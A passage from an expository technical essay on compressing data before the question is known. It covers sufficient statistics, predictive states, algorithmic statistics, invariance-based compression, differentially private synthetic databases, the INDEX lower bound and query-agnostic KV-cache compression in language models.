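The theorem requires that the range of possible observations not depend on θ. If observations are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is sufficient on its own, although the family is not exponential. The theorem also requires the summary to vary smoothly with the data. Otherwise, one could encode a thousand real numbers as one by interleaving their digits, and the number of values in a summary would be meaningless. The theorem therefore limits how many real numbers a smooth summary needs, not how many bits.

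The Cauchy distribution is the standard example of a family outside the theorem's reach. Its density is

p(x|θ) = 1 / (π[1 + (x − θ)²]),

a bell-like curve centred on θ, with much heavier tails than the normal curve. Applying Lehmann and Scheffé's test to two samples of size n gives the ratio

∏[1 + (yᵢ − θ)²] / ∏[1 + (xᵢ − θ)²].

The ratio's numerator and denominator are both polynomials in θ. The denominator's roots are the complex numbers xᵢ ± √−1, and the numerator's are yᵢ ± √−1. The ratio is constant in θ only if these roots match, which means that y is a rearrangement of x. The minimal sufficient statistic for a thousand Cauchy observations is therefore those observations in sorted order. Their average is not sufficient, because the average of any number of Cauchy observations has the same distribution as a single one.

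Gayen and Kumar find the same obstacle in a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed but less extreme, and still requires the entire sample. They point to an alternative estimation method whose answers depend only on the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares. A user of that method needs to store only these two numbers, but Blackwell's guarantee does not apply to them.

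The theorem concerns exact sufficiency, and an approximate summary can be far shorter. In a large Cauchy sample the posterior is close to a normal curve, so its centre and width are nearly enough for most decisions about θ. The problem is harder when researchers can simulate a model but cannot calculate its probabilities. They often fit such a model by *approximate Bayesian computation*, running it with many parameter values and keeping those whose output resembles the real data on a few summary statistics. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) observes that exponential families rarely need this method, because their probabilities are usually easy to calculate. The models that do need it probably have no short sufficient statistic, so researchers who use it must expect to lose information.

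Wentworth generalises the theorem to variables that are independent given θ but not identically distributed. If D numbers summarise all the information the variables contain about θ, then all but at most D of the variables must have the exponential form. Another version allows variables to influence one another, as long as each directly affects only a few others. The exceptions then come in clusters, each made up of a variable and its near neighbours. Wentworth expects low-dimensional summaries of large systems to involve mostly exponential families in practice.

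### Questions that a sufficient statistic cannot answer

Sufficiency for θ extends to any unanticipated variable W that is related to the data only through θ. Someone who knew θ would then learn nothing about W from X. Someone who has T learns nothing more about θ from X, and therefore nothing more about W:

I(X;W|T) = 0.

A seventeenth flip of the coin is such a variable. If all biases were equally likely beforehand and twelve of the first sixteen flips were heads, the chance that it lands heads is 13/18, or about 72%, whatever the order of the earlier flips.

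The fifth flip is different because it is part of the data, and a summary that is sufficient for the bias need not preserve information about individual flips. As with the fair coin, the number of heads rarely determines the fifth flip's result. With the same prior, and averaged over all possible numbers of heads, the summary loses 0.67 of the 1 bit that the record contains about the fifth flip.

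One can also ask what a specific procedure would output on the data. In an example from Gayen and Kumar, each observation is the number of successes in two trials, and the total number of successes is sufficient for the success probability. They estimate that probability by maximising the Cauchy–Schwarz likelihood instead of the usual likelihood. The samples (1, 1) and (0, 2) have the same total, but the first gives an estimate of 0.5 and the second a tie between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. Someone who kept only the total therefore cannot reproduce this estimator's answer, though they can still make decisions about the success probability as good as those made from the full data. Gayen and Kumar define sufficiency relative to an estimation method to account for this.

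A wrong model does more damage. Suppose a machine flips the coin and its flips are not independent. One record has eight heads followed by eight tails, and another alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. Both contain eight heads, so an analyst who kept only the number of heads would give a 50% chance of heads on the next flip in either case.

In another model, each flip repeats the previous one with an unknown probability, and all values of that probability are equally likely beforehand. The first record contains 14 repeats in 15 opportunities, so the chance of another repeat is 15/17. Since the last flip was tails, the chance of heads is 12%. The second record contains no repeats, and the chance of heads is 94%. To make these forecasts, an analyst needs the number of repeats and the last flip, and cannot recover either from the number of heads. The analyst also cannot use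 that summary to discover that assuming independence was a mistake, because the evidence against it was in the order of the flips.

*Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations* (Cubero, Jo and colleagues, 2019) tries to avoid the risk by assuming no model at all and treating the outcomes in a sample as arbitrary labels. It shows that all the usable information about the unknown process is in how often each outcome occurs. But it still assumes independent draws, so its summary would also miss the machine's tendency to repeat or alternate.

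### Predictive states

Two research programmes drop the assumption of independence and build the summary out of predictions instead of parameters. In *computational mechanics*, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young began in 1989, the source is the whole past of a process. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

past ~ past′ if p(future | past) = p(future | past′).

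This is the minimal map argument with the entire future in place of θ. The causal state is sufficient for predicting the future, and one can calculate it from any other sufficient summary. Causal states are also among the older schemes that Shalizi and Crutchfield connected with the information bottleneck.

A machine prints either one tail or a pair of heads at each step, with equal probability, so heads always come in runs of even length. An observer who has seen an odd number of heads since the last tail knows that the next symbol is heads. After an even number, including zero, heads has a probability of one half. Every past that contains a tail falls into one of two causal states, "odd" or "even". No fixed window of recent symbols predicts as well, because when the window contains only heads, the observer can't tell whether the number of heads since the last tail is odd or even.

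The number of causal states depends on the process. For independent flips of a coin with a known bias, there is only one, because past flips don't change the forecast. A predictor therefore doesn't need to store anything. If the bias is unknown, the state consists of the number of flips so far and the number of heads, so the set of possible states keeps growing.

*Predictive state representations*, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, extend the idea to systems that an agent can influence. A *test* is a sequence of future actions and observations, such as "step forward, see a wall, turn left, see a door". The prediction for a test is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. The agent stores predictions for a small set of *core tests*, from which it can calculate the prediction for any other test.

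For the machine that prints pairs of heads, which involves no actions, one core test is enough. Let q be the probability that the next symbol is heads. Then

p(heads, then tails) = q − 1/2 and p(two heads) = 1/2,

whichever state the machine is in. After the observer sees heads, the new value of q is 1/(2q), which turns 1/2 into 1 and 1 into 1/2. After tails, q is 1/2. The observer can continue in this way forever without mentioning any hidden state. In the common linear version, where every prediction is a weighted sum of the core ones, a system with m hidden states never needs more than m core tests.

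A predictive state can answer every query about future observations, including goals defined in terms of them, without a parametric model. Someone must still decide what counts as an observation and which actions are possible. The state can reliably answer a query about an unrecorded quantity only if the past helps predict that quantity solely by helping predict future observations. The rule linking past to future must also stay the same, and someone has to learn its probabilities from limited data. The state also discards details of the past, so an observer who stores only "odd" cannot tell whether the current run contains one head or seven.

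### Algorithmic sufficient statistics

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a more radical change in a talk in 1974, which was to do without probabilities and treat the data as a single finite string. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. One can also describe x in two parts, by giving a program that lists some set S containing x and then giving x's position in the list. The set is an *algorithmic sufficient statistic* if the two parts together are as short as the best one-part description:

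K(S) + log₂|S| = K(x), up to a constant.

In a two-part description of a string x, the first part describes the regularities in x, and the second identifies x among the strings that share them. The set that contains only x is always a sufficient statistic, but it doesn't separate the regularities in x from its other details. The minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient set with the shortest program.

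*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) illustrates this with strings of n bits that contain k ones. For a typical record of a million flips with 750,000 heads, the program that lists all such strings needs only n and k, which take a few dozen bits plus a fixed overhead, while the record's position in the list takes about 811,000 bits. The algorithmic statistic then agrees with the ordinary one. *Algorithmic Statistics* proves more generally that the two kinds of sufficiency coincide with high probability once the algorithmic definition is suitably conditioned.

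They differ when the data have structure that the model leaves out. If all 750,000 heads come first, a very short program prints the whole record, so a description that uses 811,000 bits to specify the order is far from the shortest. The set of all records with 750,000 heads is then no longer sufficient. An analyst using this definition would keep the pattern, which an analyst who assumed independent flips would discard.

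Nobody can carry out the method in general. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that no program can compute K(x) for every string, and that no practically useful approximation exists in general either. K(x) also depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, but for sixteen flips that constant may exceed the length of the data. *Algorithmic Statistics* shows that some strings have no simple statistic if the first part must list the set explicitly, because their minimal statistic is then essentially the string itself.

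An algorithmic statistic also depends on a choice of queries, because its definition assumes that later users will ask about the regularities and not the remainder. For the typical record of a million flips, the statistic is the number of flips and the number of heads, so someone asking whether the fifth flip was heads can only guess, with a 75% chance of being right.

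## Compressing for a whole class of questions

A sufficient statistic is enough for every decision about a parameter, but finding one requires a probability model of the data. Someone who archives photographs has no such model and cannot list the questions that later users will ask. They may still know a property that those questions share, for example that slightly brightening a photograph never changes the answer, and they can use that property to define the query class.

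### Queries that ignore certain changes

Dubois and colleagues write x ~ x′ if harmless changes, which never affect the answer, turn x into x′. The query class contains every variable W for which

p(w|x) = p(w|x′) whenever x ~ x′.

Under log loss, the worst excess risk over this class is

D(X,Z) = max [H(W|Z) − H(W|X)], taken over all W in the class.

Checking every W is impossible, but one query can stand in for all the others. A *maximal invariant* M(X) is a function that has the same value for two inputs exactly when they are equivalent:

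M(x) = M(x′) if and only if x ~ x′.

If the answers to a class of questions about a point in the plane don't change when the point is rotated about the origin, M is the point's distance from the origin. If the answers to a class of questions about a list don't depend on its order, M is the number of times each item occurs.

M(X) belongs to the query class, and it is the hardest member. Every W in the class depends on X only through M(X), so the excess risk for W is

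I(X;W|Z) = I(M(X);W|Z) ≤ H(M(X)|Z),

with equality when W is M(X) itself. A summary that allows someone to recover M(X) is therefore adequate for the whole class.

The minimum rate follows from the same quantities. If the worst excess risk may be at most δ bits, then

I(X;Z) ≥ I(M(X);Z) = H(M(X)) − H(M(X)|Z) ≥ H(M(X)) − δ.

A compressor can reach this limit by storing M(X) most of the time and a blank with probability δ/H(M(X)). Dubois and colleagues call the result the *rate-invariance theorem*:

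Rate(δ) = H(M(X)) − δ, or zero if δ exceeds H(M(X)).

For sixteen fair coin flips and questions whose answers don't depend on the order of the flips, M(X) is the number of heads, which has an entropy of 3.05 bits. Accepting predictions that are up to 1 bit worse on average cuts the rate to 2.05 bits. The lower-rate scheme omits the count about a third of the time, and the user then learns nothing about the sequence.

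The saving compared with lossless compression is H(X|M(X)), the bits needed to record which of the equivalent inputs occurred. For example, a network of 20 people in which each of the 190 pairs is connected independently with probability one half takes 190 bits to record. If no later question depends on who is who, about 61 of those bits are unnecessary, because nearly every such network has 20! equally likely labellings.

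If no change is harmless, M(X) is X and the rate is H(X), the rate of a lossless encoding. If any two inputs with the same label are equivalent, M(X) is the label, and the minimum rate is what an information bottleneck needs to preserve a label that the source determines. Treating more changes as harmless gives a shorter summary that serves fewer queries. At δ = 0, the theorem also holds for squared error, classification error and most other common losses.

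### Training a compressor on distorted copies

Nobody has a formula for the maximal invariant of a photograph, but engineers have *augmentations*, random distortions such as cropping, shifting and recolouring that should leave the answers unchanged. Dubois and colleagues developed two training methods that use them. Both randomly distort an image x, encode the distorted copy as z, and penalise −log₂ q(z), the length of z in bits under a learned code q.

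The variational invariant compressor (VIC) also trains a decoder to reconstruct the undistorted original, so it minimises the average of

−log q(z) − β log q(x|z).

The decoder never has to reproduce the distortion, so bits that describe it only make the encoding longer. The other method, BINCE, replaces reconstruction with a matching test from contrastive learning, a way of training general-purpose representations. The network receives the encoding of a second distorted copy of the same image, mixed with encodings of other images, and learns to pick out the match.

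Dubois and colleagues compressed points scattered in a banana shape, for queries that don't depend on horizontal position. An ordinary neural compressor used 4.86 bits per point. VIC used 2.93 bits, with slightly less error on those queries. It saved bits by dividing the plane into horizontal stripes, which avoids encoding horizontal position.

On handwritten digits, widening the range of distortions cut VIC's rate from 185 to 79 bits, while accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.9%. Replacing each distorted copy with a random image of the same digit, so that only the digit's identity mattered, reduced the rate to 5.7 bits, against a theoretical minimum of 3.3. Compressing for the broader class of queries therefore took more than ten times as many bits as compressing for the single query. Each result comes from a single run.

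VIC did worse on photographs. On STL10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, BINCE used 121 times fewer bits than the lossless PNG format at the same accuracy, but VIC reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points. Dubois and colleagues found no two images with different labels and the same VIC encoding, so they concluded that the encodings still contained the label information but the classifier had trouble extracting it.

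For their largest test, they started from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match 400 million images with their accompanying texts. This training in effect treats an image and its caption as equivalent. They left CLIP unchanged, trained a small compressor for its output on a separate set of images, and applied the compressor to eight datasets that they had not used to train it.

| Dataset | JPEG size per image (bits) | Saving over JPEG | Accuracy from summary | Accuracy of a supervised model on full images |
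|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (varied objects) | 1,490,000 | 1,104× | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 47,100 | 35× | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| PCam (tissue samples) | 96,000 | 64× | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Cars | 192,000 | 131× | 79.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR10 (tiny photographs) | 10,500 | 7× | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| Food | 154,000 | 109× | 88.3% | 81.8% |
| Pets | 181,000 | 150× | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| Caltech (varied objects) | 169,000 | 126× | 93.4% | 94.5% |

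The summaries take between 1,200 and 1,500 bits on every dataset, so the reduction in size depends mostly on how large the JPEG files were. CLIP's uncompressed output was already 98 times smaller than an ImageNet JPEG, and the added compressor made it another 11 times smaller. Compared with uncompressed CLIP, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the tissue samples and by no more than 1.2 points on any other dataset. The large advantage on Cars comes from CLIP's training rather than compression.

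Dubois and colleagues also report that the summaries lose no label information on these datasets, since no two images with different labels shared a summary. This is weak evidence because summaries of more than 1,000 bits can easily differ for every image in a dataset, and then the check would find no loss whatever the summaries contained.

The results on telescope images were more modest. Across 37 questions about the shapes of galaxies, the CLIP-based summary was about 30% smaller than ordinary WebP at a similar error. CLIP was trained on captioned web images, which rarely show galaxies, so the invariance it had learned suited them less well.

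### Telling a 6 from a 9

The theorem does not cover queries outside the class. For example, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. If an engineer declares that rotations never matter, the two digits are equivalent and M(X) is the same for both. When sixes and nines are equally common, someone with only M(X) can only guess which digit it was. A smaller δ does not help, because δ limits the excess risk only for queries that ignore rotation.

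*RECON* (2025) describes the same failure in networks that treat all rotations alike. These networks give a 6 and a 9 equivalent representations, which makes the two hard to separate in later tasks. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) isolates the effect with a dataset of only sixes, rotated around the circle so that they differ systematically only in orientation. Networks with full rotational symmetry could not solve the task. Networks that learned how much rotation to ignore converged on half a circle and avoided the problem.

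Counting only small rotations as harmless does not fix the definition, because equivalence is transitive. If tilting a digit by 30 degrees always gives an equivalent image, then six such tilts make a 6 equivalent to a 9. Training on augmentations can avoid this, because a compressor that learns to recover upright digits from copies tilted by up to 30 degrees never has to treat an upright 6 and an upright 9 as the same. *RECON* instead groups images by the features that rotation leaves unchanged and estimates the usual orientation within each group separately, which gives sixes and nines different natural poses.

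### Features for an unknown attribute

A very short summary may be unable to guarantee a useful answer to the worst query. If there is room for only one number, any choice may be useless for some query, so an engineer might prefer the number that helps most on average. Huang, Makur and colleagues (2019) work out which features to keep in that case in *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*.

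Suppose a camera inspects objects that are red or blue and round or square, with all four kinds equally common. Y is an object's true colour and shape, and X is the camera's reading, which gets the shape wrong 10% of the time and the colour wrong 30% of the time. Each crate comes from one of two factories, the unanticipated variable W, which make the four kinds in slightly different proportions. The engineer must decide what to record about each reading before learning how the factories differ.

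The method starts from a matrix that measures how far X and Y are from being independent:

B(y,x) = [p(x,y) − p(x)p(y)] / √(p(x)p(y)).

Every entry is zero if X and Y are independent. A *singular value decomposition* splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a function of x and a function of y, ordered from strongest to weakest. Applied to B, it gives the *modal decomposition*

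p(x,y) = p(x)p(y)[1 + σ₁f₁(x)g₁(y) + σ₂f₂(x)g₂(y) + …], with 1 ≥ σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each fᵢ has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the others, and the same is true of the gᵢ. The correlation between fᵢ(X) and gᵢ(Y) is σᵢ. The first pair, f₁ and g₁, has the highest correlation possible between a function of X and a function of Y. Each later pair has the highest correlation possible among functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The full set of fᵢ is sufficient for Y.

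For the camera there are three features. The first is shape, which is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, with σ₁ = 0.8. The second is colour, with σ₂ = 0.4. The third is the product of shape and colour, which distinguishes red circles and blue squares from the other kinds, with σ₃ = 0.32.

These numbers are the fractions of a difference between factories that remain in the readings. If a factory makes 52% circles instead of 50%, the camera reports 51.6%, so 0.8 of the difference remains. If it makes 52% red objects instead of 50%, the camera reports 50.8%, so 0.4 remains. The number of readings needed to detect a small difference grows with the inverse square of its size in the readings, so the colour difference takes about four times as many readings to detect as the shape difference.

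Huang and colleagues turn this into a game against nature. Nature picks the effect of W on Y at random, favouring no direction over any other. Without seeing the choice, the designer picks k features of X, and then has to infer W from their averages over many samples. The chance of error falls exponentially as samples accumulate, and the average speed of that fall is at most proportional to

σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ².

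The k leading features reach this limit. In the camera example, shape alone achieves 71% of the speed possible with all three features, and shape with colour achieves 89%. Huang and colleagues derive the same features from several other starting points, including a cooperative version of the game, in which nature chooses the attributes that are easiest to detect, and a symmetric form of the information bottleneck. They therefore call the features *universal*.

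Their universality depends on the choice of Y. Shape ranks above colour because it is the better guide to the true object, and W affects the readings only through the true object. If W affected X directly, with no direction favoured, any k uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance one would do equally well on average. The guarantee also holds only on average. If the factories differ only in colour, an engineer who recorded only shape cannot tell them apart, however many objects the crate contains.

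The theorem assumes *weak dependence*, which means that learning W changes the distribution of Y only slightly. Huang and colleagues measure the change by

Σ (p(y|w) − p(y))² / p(y)

and prove their results in the limit where it approaches zero. For a factory that makes 52% circles, it is 0.0016. For one that makes nothing but circles, it is 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees the ranking. The assumption makes the mathematics manageable because information then behaves like squared distance. If X and Y are themselves weakly dependent, for example, their mutual information is approximately half the sum of the σᵢ², in nats. For the camera's colour reading alone, this gives 0.080 against a true value of 0.082. For the more reliable shape reading, it gives 0.32 against 0.37.

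One can find the leading features without building the whole matrix. The average of gᵢ(Y) when X = x is σᵢfᵢ(x), and the same holds with the roles exchanged. So one can start with almost any function of Y, average it for each x, rescale the result to variance one, average that for each y, and repeat. The procedure converges to the strongest pair.

Huang and colleagues tried the approach on handwritten digits, extracting features from the dependence between different blocks of the same image. They used the labels only afterwards, to train a classifier on the features. The classifier got 3.02% of the digits wrong, compared with 3.05% for a neural network with two hidden layers. The features were therefore useful for answering a query that had not been used to choose them. However, the theory does not explain this success, because it assumes weak dependence, and an image nearly always determines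 its digit.

### Counting rows in a database

Suppose X is a database, and users will later ask what fraction of its rows meet some condition, such as "over 60 and a smoker". *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy* (Blum, Ligett and Roth, 2013) studies these *counting queries*. One possible summary is a random sample of rows, from which a user can estimate any such fraction.

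*Hoeffding's inequality* bounds the chance of a misleading sample. For m rows drawn independently and a single query,

P(error > α) ≤ 2 exp(−2mα²).

The chance that at least one of N queries goes wrong is at most N times as large. To keep it below η, it is enough to take

m ≥ ln(2N/η) / (2α²).

For 1,000 queries, a maximum error of 0.05, and 95% confidence that every answer stays within it, the formula gives ln(40,000)/0.005, or 2,120 rows. For a million queries it gives 3,501. The formula does not depend on the size of the database, so the same sample is large enough for a hundred thousand rows or ten billion. Reducing the error increases the sample far more than adding queries does, because halving the permitted error quadruples the number of rows needed.

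If someone can list the queries in advance, storing the answers may take less space than storing a sample. An answer rounded to one of ten evenly spaced values is within 0.05 of the truth and takes about 3.3 bits. A thousand answers take about 3,300 bits, while a sample of 2,120 rows with 100 yes-or-no columns takes 212,000. For a million queries, the answers take about 3.3 million bits, but the sample grows to just 3,501 rows, or 350,100 bits.

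The guarantee is less useful for rare conditions, because an error of 0.05 is large when only 1% of rows satisfy the condition. It also holds only if the query class is fixed without looking at the sample. Someone who has seen the sample can ask what fraction of the database consists of the sampled rows, and the estimate from the sample will be 100% even if the true fraction is close to zero.

### Infinitely many queries

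We can't count the queries when there are infinitely many, as with "what fraction of people have an income between a and b?" for all numbers a and b. But many of these queries select the same rows, so we can count the distinct selections instead. A million people with different incomes allow only about 500 billion of these, and by the same formula, 6,126 sampled rows are enough for all of them.

The *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* lets us remove even this weak dependence on the size of the database. A query class *shatters* a set of possible rows if, for every subset, some query selects exactly that subset. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Intervals shatter any two different incomes, since an interval can include neither, either one or both. They cannot shatter three, because an interval that contains the lowest and the highest also contains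 the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. *VizRec* (2018) notes that it rises to 2d for queries that combine d separate intervals.

For a class of VC dimension V, a sample whose size is proportional to

V log(1/α) / α²

can answer every query to within α. Since V is never more than log₂ N for a class of N queries, this covers large finite classes too. *The VC-Dimension of Queries and Selectivity Estimation Through Sampling* (2011) applies the idea inside database software, to estimate from one sample how many rows a query will return. *VizRec* uses it to limit the risk of recommending a chart whose pattern is an accident of the data.

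If the class of queries has a large VC dimension, a summary can discard little of the database, because accurate answers to all the queries would let someone reconstruct most of a database drawn from the shattered set.

### Synthetic databases

A random sample contains real people's records, so publishing it may reveal private information. Blum and colleagues instead construct a *synthetic database* of made-up rows that gives nearly the same answers as the original. They require *differential privacy*, which means replacing one person's row changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

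Their construction uses sampling only as a proof that a good summary exists. Since a random sample of m rows has a positive chance of answering every query accurately, some database of m rows must do so. A list of all possible databases of that size therefore contains at least one good candidate for any original. The mechanism finds each candidate's largest error over the query class and chooses a candidate at random, with probability proportional to

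exp(−ε n × largest error / 2),

where n is the number of rows in the original. One person's row can change an answer by at most 1/n, so it has little effect on these probabilities. Bad candidates vastly outnumber good ones, but their number does not depend on n, while their relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. With enough people in the original, the mechanism almost always picks a good candidate.

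Blum and colleagues prove that the error is at most of the order of

[(V log R + log(1/η)) / (εn)]^(1/3),

where R is the number of possible rows and η is the chance of failure. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many people.

If records have 100 yes-or-no columns, and a query can require a yes, require a no, or ignore each column, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible queries, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. To answer them all with an error of at most 0.1, 95% confidence and ε = 1, the steps of the proof give a synthetic database of about 22,100 rows and require an original database of about 61 million people. Without the privacy requirement, 5,678 random rows from a database of any size would be enough. The more common method of adding independent noise to each answer would not work here, because the noise needed grows in proportion to the number of queries.

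Nobody could run the general mechanism at this scale, because it would have to score about 2^2,200,000 candidates. Blum and colleagues give a fast algorithm for intervals, which divides the range into segments with roughly equal numbers of people and puts the same number of synthetic points in each. The algorithm requires values from a finite list. They prove that with unrestricted real numbers, no differentially private summary can guarantee accurate answers to all interval queries, even though the VC dimension is only 2. They also cite a later result by Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan that producing private synthetic data is computationally hard even for queries about two columns at a time. Publishing noisy answers to those queries is computationally easy, so the difficulty comes from requiring the summary to have the form of a database.

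Because the mechanism scores candidates only on the chosen class, its output can be wrong about anything else. Suppose that half the people in a database smoke, the same half have a chronic cough, and the class contains only queries about single columns. A synthetic database in which half the people smoke and half have a cough, but the two are unrelated, gets a perfect score even though only 25% of its people have both, instead of 50%. A random sample would preserve the connection, because the query class determines only how many rows to draw, not which ones. *A Minimax Distortion View of Differentially Private Query Release* (2014) applies a similar idea to private data, generating the synthetic database without reference to any particular set of queries and then fitting a separate estimator to each query.

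## What it costs to compress before the question is known

Ruling out questions shortens a summary only if the remaining questions have something in common. Sometimes they don't, even though each has a very short answer. Theoretical computer scientists study this situation with a problem called INDEX, which shows how much longer a summary must be when the question isn't known in advance.

### One bit or 531

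Alice has a string of n random bits and sends Bob a single message. After receiving it, Bob learns a position in the string and must name the bit there without asking Alice anything. How long must her message be for him to be wrong with probability at most ε?

Write X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) for the string, M for the message, and

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

for the entropy of an event with probability ε. Anyone who has M can work out what Bob would guess for each position. The only thing left to learn about a bit is whether the guess is wrong, so H(Xᵢ|M) ≤ h(ε). The uncertainty about the whole string is at most the sum over its positions, which is n·h(ε). Before the message arrived it was n bits, and therefore

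length of M ≥ I(X;M) = n − H(X|M) ≥ n(1 − h(ε)).

For 1,000 bits and a 10% chance of error, the binary entropy h(0.1) is 0.469, so Alice must send at least 531 bits. If she first learns which bit Bob wants, she can send only that bit, and Bob is never wrong.

To get the average error down to 10%, Alice can simply send the first 800 of 1,000 bits and let Bob guess the other 200, half of which he will get right. All the errors then fall in those 200 positions. Better codes spread the errors evenly, and on long strings they come close to 531 bits per thousand. No code can achieve this error with fewer, even if Alice and Bob agree on a list of random numbers beforehand.

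The INDEX argument depends on the bits being independent. For a string with entropy H(X), the bound becomes H(X) − n·h(ε), and a thousand copies of one coin flip fit into a single bit. A contract or a novel falls somewhere between independent bits and identical copies, so INDEX can't be used to predict how far a real text will compress, which depends on how much the answers to different queries overlap.

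### A theorem about the KV cache

Haverbeck and colleagues measure this overlap for the KV cache, the store of keys and values that a language model builds up as it reads. They consider a single attention head, one of the many units in a model that perform attention in parallel. For a query q, the head returns a weighted average of the stored values,

Att(q) = Σ wᵢ(q) vᵢ, with wᵢ(q) proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

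where d is the number of dimensions of a key. The compressor replaces the cache with K weighted entries, which need not come from the original. Its error is the squared distance between the old output and the new one, averaged over the queries that arrive later.

Let a(q) be the attention that an entry receives from q compared with the average entry, so that 1 is an average share. The entry's *response* to q has two parts,

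a(q)·[v − Att(q)] and V·[a(q) − 1],

where V is the greatest length a value can have. The first part is the entry's pull on the weighted sum of values, and the second is its effect on the total by which the head divides that sum. If two entries have the same responses to every likely query, the compressor can drop one and give its weight to the other without changing any output.

The *response covariance* is the covariance of these responses across the cache, with each query weighted by how often it will occur. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure how much the entries' responses to the queries differ along each of a set of independent directions. There are a few large eigenvalues when the cache holds a few crucial passages among much filler, and many when it holds a table of unrelated facts, any of which may be queried.

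The smallest error that a compressor can guarantee is then, up to constant factors,

with the query distribution known: (λ_{K/3+1} + λ_{K/3+2} + …) / K

with the query distribution unknown: (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / K.

If the distribution is known, a compressor can preserve the K/3 strongest directions exactly and randomly sample the rest, so its error bound depends only on the tail of the spectrum. If the distribution is unknown, the strongest directions can't be identified, and the bound depends on the sum of the whole spectrum, the trace of the covariance. Drawing K entries at random already achieves this second bound. More sophisticated query-agnostic methods may do better on particular contexts, but none can improve on that guarantee in general.

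Suppose K is 300, V is 1, and the covariance has 50 eigenvalues of 2 and 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. The trace is 101, which gives a query-agnostic rate of about 0.34. Removing the 100 largest eigenvalues leaves a sum of 0.95, which gives a query-aware rate of about 0.003.

### Where one error is zero and the other is not

To prove the gap, Haverbeck and colleagues build a context that works like INDEX. It has 2K entries, twice as many as the compressor may keep. The keys have equal length and are far apart, so a query that matches one of them retrieves its value almost exactly. The values are also far apart and average to zero. A neutral query, the zero vector, gives all entries equal attention, so it returns zero.

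Each possible query distribution mixes the neutral query with lookups of one particular key k. A compressor given k can achieve exactly zero error with two entries, one pairing k with a value w and the other pairing −k with −w. The neutral query weights them equally, so they cancel and give zero as before. A lookup of k puts nearly all its attention on the first entry, and making w slightly longer than the original value corrects for the attention that goes to the second.

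A compressor that does not know the key must reproduce 2K values from K entries. Because those values are far apart, each stored value can approximate at most one of them, so at least half of the lookups have an error of at least a fixed fraction of V. This holds even if the compressor creates new entries instead of selecting existing ones. The guaranteed fraction is tiny, though. If every query is a lookup, the mean squared error is at least V²/80,000, so the theorem describes how the error grows but not how large it is in a working model.

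Knowing the query distribution also stops helping when that distribution is broad. If lookups are spread evenly over all 2K keys, a query-aware compressor has the same trouble as a query-agnostic one.

These lower bounds assume *sharp attention*, meaning that a query can single out one entry among K competitors. This requires that keys and queries can reach a length of 8·d^(1/4)·√(ln K), and that keys and values have at least 10 ln K dimensions. For a budget of 6,152 entries, the second condition requires 88 dimensions, and attention heads commonly have 128. A trained head may still never attend that sharply to the texts it processes. When attention is less sharp, there are compressors with much stronger guarantees for every input. The upper bounds hold whether or not attention is sharp.

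An engineer usually has a rough idea of the queries. Haverbeck and colleagues therefore let the engineer specify features of the entries that are likely to matter, and give an algorithm that protects those features while it repeatedly halves the cache. If the features are well chosen, the error approaches the query-aware rate, apart from a factor that grows logarithmically with the length of the text. If the features are useless, the algorithm is still about as good as random sampling.

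One experiment applied a version of this to the longest texts in LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, using the open model Qwen3-32B. The full cache held up to 130,944 entries, and the compressed cache held 6,152.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 37.04% | 4.65 |
| Clustering with 128 protected features | 37.04% | 4.65 |
| Clustering with 64 protected features | 35.19% | 4.60 |
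| ScissorHands | 35.19% | 4.60 |
| SnapKV | 34.26% | 4.57 |
| Random sampling | 34.26% | 4.57 |
| StreamingLLM | 32.41% | 4.50 |

The differences in the table are too small to rank the methods. This part of the test has 108 questions. The best result is 40 correct answers, the worst is 35, and guessing would get 27. Random sampling did as well as SnapKV, even though SnapKV had the full cache while the model read the text and random sampling did not. That fits the theorem, but the uncompressed model barely beats guessing on this test, so the test would hide most differences between methods.

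### Hiding the question from working methods

Experiments that run the same compressor with and without the question measure the loss in performance more directly. *ResKV* (Zhan, Chen and Shang, 2026) reports such an experiment on LongBench, an older collection of 16 tasks that include question answering, summarisation and code completion. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 48.93 points with its full cache, and the table shows its scores with part of the cache.

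| Share of cache kept | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV, question visible | 44.59 | 47.07 | 47.61 | 47.99 |
| SnapKV, question hidden | 34.79 | 40.63 | 43.67 | 45.17 |
| Ada-KV, question visible | 45.64 | 47.25 | 48.06 | 48.18 |
| Ada-KV, question hidden | 36.26 | 42.10 | 44.78 | 45.95 |

Hiding the question lowers SnapKV's score by 9.8 points when it keeps 10% of the cache, but by only 2.8 points when it keeps 40%. The same pattern holds for Ada-KV, which divides the budget unevenly among attention heads, and for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. A compressor that sees the question can discard 90% of the cache with little loss, and it scores roughly the same as one that keeps four times as many entries without seeing the question.

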